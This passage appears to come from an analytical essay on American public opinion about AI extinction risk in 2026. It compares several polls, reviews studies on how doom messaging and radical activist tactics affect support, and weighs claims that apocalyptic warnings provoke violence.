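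This majority is less firm than it sounds. The question didn't specify a timeframe, and the published results have no "not sure" column, so people who had never thought about it apparently had to choose. Majorities called all five predictions likely, including two that are hard to reconcile: 61 per cent thought AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 per cent thought it would become too intellectually advanced for people to control. At least 24 per cent must have called both likely. Only 47 per cent expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, so at least 6 per cent thought AI would probably destroy humanity but didn't expect its effect to be mostly negative.

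Other polls have produced very different figures. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that only 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters polled in May and June 2026 thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

A week after Jacob Coxon's resignation, headlines were citing a figure of 63 per cent, as in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The figure came from a Public First poll of 2,064 adults for Politico, and it included everyone who saw at least a moderate risk. A blog post, SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), gives the breakdown: 17 per cent called it almost certain that AI would someday destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) instead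 understated the concern, reporting that about two-thirds warned of "moderate risk", when more than half of those people had chosen a stronger answer.

Two later polls differ even more. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In October, a poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post* found that 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

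| Poll | Date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | Whether AI will destroy humanity at some point | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico | September 2026 | The risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate, 37% significant or almost certain |
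| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | Concern that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| ABC News and *Washington Post* | October 2026 | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high |

The answers that require a strong opinion are fairly close together, at 27, 33 and 37 per cent. So perhaps a third of Americans think the danger is high. The larger majorities include many people who answered "moderate" or "somewhat concerned", answers that someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent could honestly give.

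### Did the September alarm change anyone's mind?

SmarterArticles says the September week changed the poll results. The 63 per cent is higher than the 53 per cent from the previous autumn, but the two polls asked different questions, so the difference could come entirely from the wording.

Polls that repeat the same question are better evidence, and they suggest that much of the change came earlier. YouGov (2025) found that concern about AI ending the human race had grown since March of that year. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026. At the end of September, after three weeks of alarming news, it was 53 per cent.

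That question is about daily life, so fear of extinction could have risen without affecting the answers. But if the alarm had made people much more hostile to AI in general, some of that hostility should have shown up in the answers.

The public also hasn't adopted the most extreme remedy. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov poll from the week after Amodei's essay, reports that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own initiative, but want to slow development rather than stop it. In a Quinnipiac University poll later that month, 47 per cent chose slowing down from four options, while 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. In October, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

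Support for drastic measures depends heavily on the alternative. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent agreed that AI is "good enough" and that development should pause, against 31 per cent who preferred to carry on. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, describes a June poll in which 1,007 likely voters chose between two options at a time. It found that 63 per cent preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but 66 per cent preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban. Campaigners for a ban could cite the first result as evidence of public support, and their opponents could cite the second against them. The second is more informative, because legislators can choose standards as well as a ban or no regulation.

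### A fear that few people vote on

The Argument also asked voters for their two most important issues, and only 6 per cent named AI. Twenty-seven per cent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but a quarter of all voters thought so and still didn't put AI in their top two. About one in thirteen of those who expected extinction therefore named AI, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else, so expecting extinction made almost no difference to whether someone treated AI as a priority.

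Earlier in the year, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in a poll by Blue Rose Research (2026), though it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. Both polls predate September, and AI may rank higher now.

People can also care a lot about AI but worry more about other risks than extinction. In the ABC News poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65 per cent saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing. Extinction came last among the reported risks. When Quinnipiac University asked which worried people more, 52 per cent said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent said autonomous AI agents doing so. It is still remarkable that a third of the public chose AI agents, given how recently that was a subject for specialists.

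In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. But respondents rated each goal separately, so they could rate one highly without giving up anything else.

Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. He compares it with the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights in the United States. Before the ruling was overturned, polls had not shown how badly that would hurt Republicans.

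Another explanation is that people think there is nothing they can do. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the pollsters that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving lorries. He also brought up *The Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Someone in his position could sincerely believe that AI might kill everyone and still sensibly vote based on wages.

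SmarterArticles goes further and says "nothing happened" after the September warnings, but both of its examples come from before September. One is a London march in February 2026 that drew about 300 people, which PauseAI called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. The other is Gallup's March survey, which didn't include AI in its list of 16 national problems, so people couldn't pick it. PauseAI's weekly volunteer sign-ups rose nearly sevenfold in the week of Coxon's warning, from a very low base.

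### What happens when people hear the argument

The most direct evidence on exposure comes from a book event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then talked for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and took questions from the audience. People answered the same questions about AI risk before and after the event. The organisers could match both sets of answers for 89 of the about 180 attendees.

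In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if AI companies could proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges and it moved from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them.

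Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but two is too few to mean much.

So an hour with one of the most pessimistic people in the field didn't repel this audience. But most people who find such claims absurd would have stayed at home. There was no comparison group, nobody checked whether the effect lasted, and some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Forty people answered only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed. Soares and Kestin also wrote the paper themselves.

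A common objection to talk of extinction is that it draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), with three online experiments and 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants remained more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

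This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that people have a fixed amount of worry and that worrying about extinction leaves less for other harms. It doesn't settle whether governments face a similar tradeoff. A parliament has limited time, and a minister who spends the year on superintelligence may have less time for discrimination by hiring software, however worried voters are about both.

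### Can radicals help moderates?

The radical flank effect is the influence of a movement's extreme wing on support for its moderate wing. Radicals might make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or they might make the whole movement look unreasonable.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate one. They ran two online experiments, on animal rights and climate activism, with 2,772 participants. Everyone read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of another group in the same movement that varied. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property or violence, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, and identified with it and supported it more. Radical demands alone did not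 have this effect.

The experiments give little reason to expect the best-known extreme figures in the AI debate, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, to make moderates more popular. These figures have radical beliefs and demands, but they pursue them by writing books and talking to politicians. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the common simplification of the result, "extremists help moderates", to AI. The experiments also give no clear reason to expect harm.

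The finding applies better to groups such as Stop AI, which uses civil disobedience, although blocking a door is much milder than the violence described in the experiments. It may not apply even to them, because the participants read descriptions that clearly separated the moderate group from the radical one, while most of the public has probably never heard of PauseAI or Stop AI. Someone who thinks of everyone worried about AI as a "doomer" has no moderate group to compare the radicals with.

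The experiments also don't show that radical tactics help a movement overall. In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protest reduced popular support for the movements that used it. Both results can be true, because a moderate group can gain support by contrast with radicals while the cause they share loses it. Neither study measured whether the tactics led to changes in the law.

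### The dispute over blunt messages

People in the AI safety community disagree about whether to state their worst fears plainly. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI in 2024, reports interviews with 17 specialists from March 2023 to February 2024. When asked what mistakes the community had made, several mentioned putting people off with "weird or extreme views". Others said it relied too much on theoretical arguments, was too insular, or had called for an unhelpful pause.

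The interviewees are experts on AI safety rather than public opinion, so their answers are mostly evidence of what the community believes about its image. Many of them criticized the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but nobody from the institute took part, although the interviewer invited some of its staff. The interviews also took place before the public had shown much interest either way.

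A 2026 Transformer essay on the movement's narrow base argues that the community warned the public before building a coalition that could act on people's anxiety. At a protest outside Anthropic's office in March, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, carried signs with slogans like "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER". The essay recommends starting with more widely shared worries, such as jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says these are the worries people feel now, adding that "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet" (the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films).

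Transformer cites a survey of 17 experts from two years earlier that found the same leading complaints. That survey is evidently the FAR AI study, so Transformer and the study shouldn't count as independent support. The polls are better evidence for Transformer's recommendation, since more people worry about jobs and hacking than about extinction, but they don't show that mentioning extinction drives anyone away. In July 2023, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates agreed in a 2024 survey, so the reaction may depend a good deal on the audience.

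In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares argues that people should say bluntly what they believe, and that listeners respond much better to a speaker who treats the danger as a sensible thing to worry about than to one who seems embarrassed by it. His evidence is mainly his own experience of such conversations, which could be skewed because politicians who react badly may not invite him back.

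Others object that softened claims mislead people. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture accused people of publicly supporting weaker measures, because those seemed more achievable, while privately wanting to stop AI development. If enough people do this, politicians conclude that hardly any experts want a halt, which makes a halt less achievable. Coxon made a related complaint about executives who express fear in private but use milder words with the press.

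There is some support for the claim that softened messages fail, since the careful statement that AI company employees signed in July 2026 drew far less notice than Coxon's thread. But nobody has shown that the thread persuaded a larger share of its readers.

Much of this dispute confuses how plainly someone speaks with how extreme their view is. Hubinger was blunt about a risk of more than 10 per cent, and someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain can be evasive about it. The argument from honesty supports plain speaking by everyone, including moderates and people who think the risk is small, but it doesn't support putting the most pessimistic people on television more often. Campaigners can also follow Transformer's advice honestly, provided that those who talk about jobs really care about them.

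Who gives a warning may matter more than how it is worded. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, although about half of Politico's respondents thought the AI leaders issuing warnings believed what they were saying. An experiment that varied the speaker, the stated probability and the proposed remedy separately would do more to settle the dispute than further interviews with insiders.

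### Do apocalyptic warnings cause violence?

Some people would also tone down the language to reduce the risk of violence. Abrams argues that people who expect an apocalypse tolerate more risk and become more willing to support or commit extreme acts to prevent it. Abrams compares talk of AI doom with the propaganda of Islamic State and of white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse, and cites the firebombing of Sam Altman's home as a sign that talk of AI doom is having the same effect.

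The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence consists of a few cases and analogies. Abrams also mentions a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans believed they were living in the end times. Almost none of them are violent, so the belief must be a very poor predictor of violence. The same is true of the fear of AI. If 53 per cent of American adults think AI will probably destroy humanity, that is well over 100 million people, yet there are no more than five known attacks that this fear might have caused. Polls can't rule out the narrower worry that such warnings might lead a single listener to violence.

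Abrams wants companies to be open about the risks but to speak from "facts and not fear". Someone who sincerely believes there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction would find that hard, because an accurate report of the belief is frightening. Abrams's examples of apocalyptic language even include a very mild warning, Altman's remark to the Senate that if AI goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

Transformer's essay suggests a different response to the same attack. It also treats the violence as a possible consequence of the alarm, but mainly because frightened people had so few political outlets. Its remedy is to give them something lawful and useful to do. This is as untested as Abrams's advice, but it has the advantage of not requiring anyone to say less than they believe.
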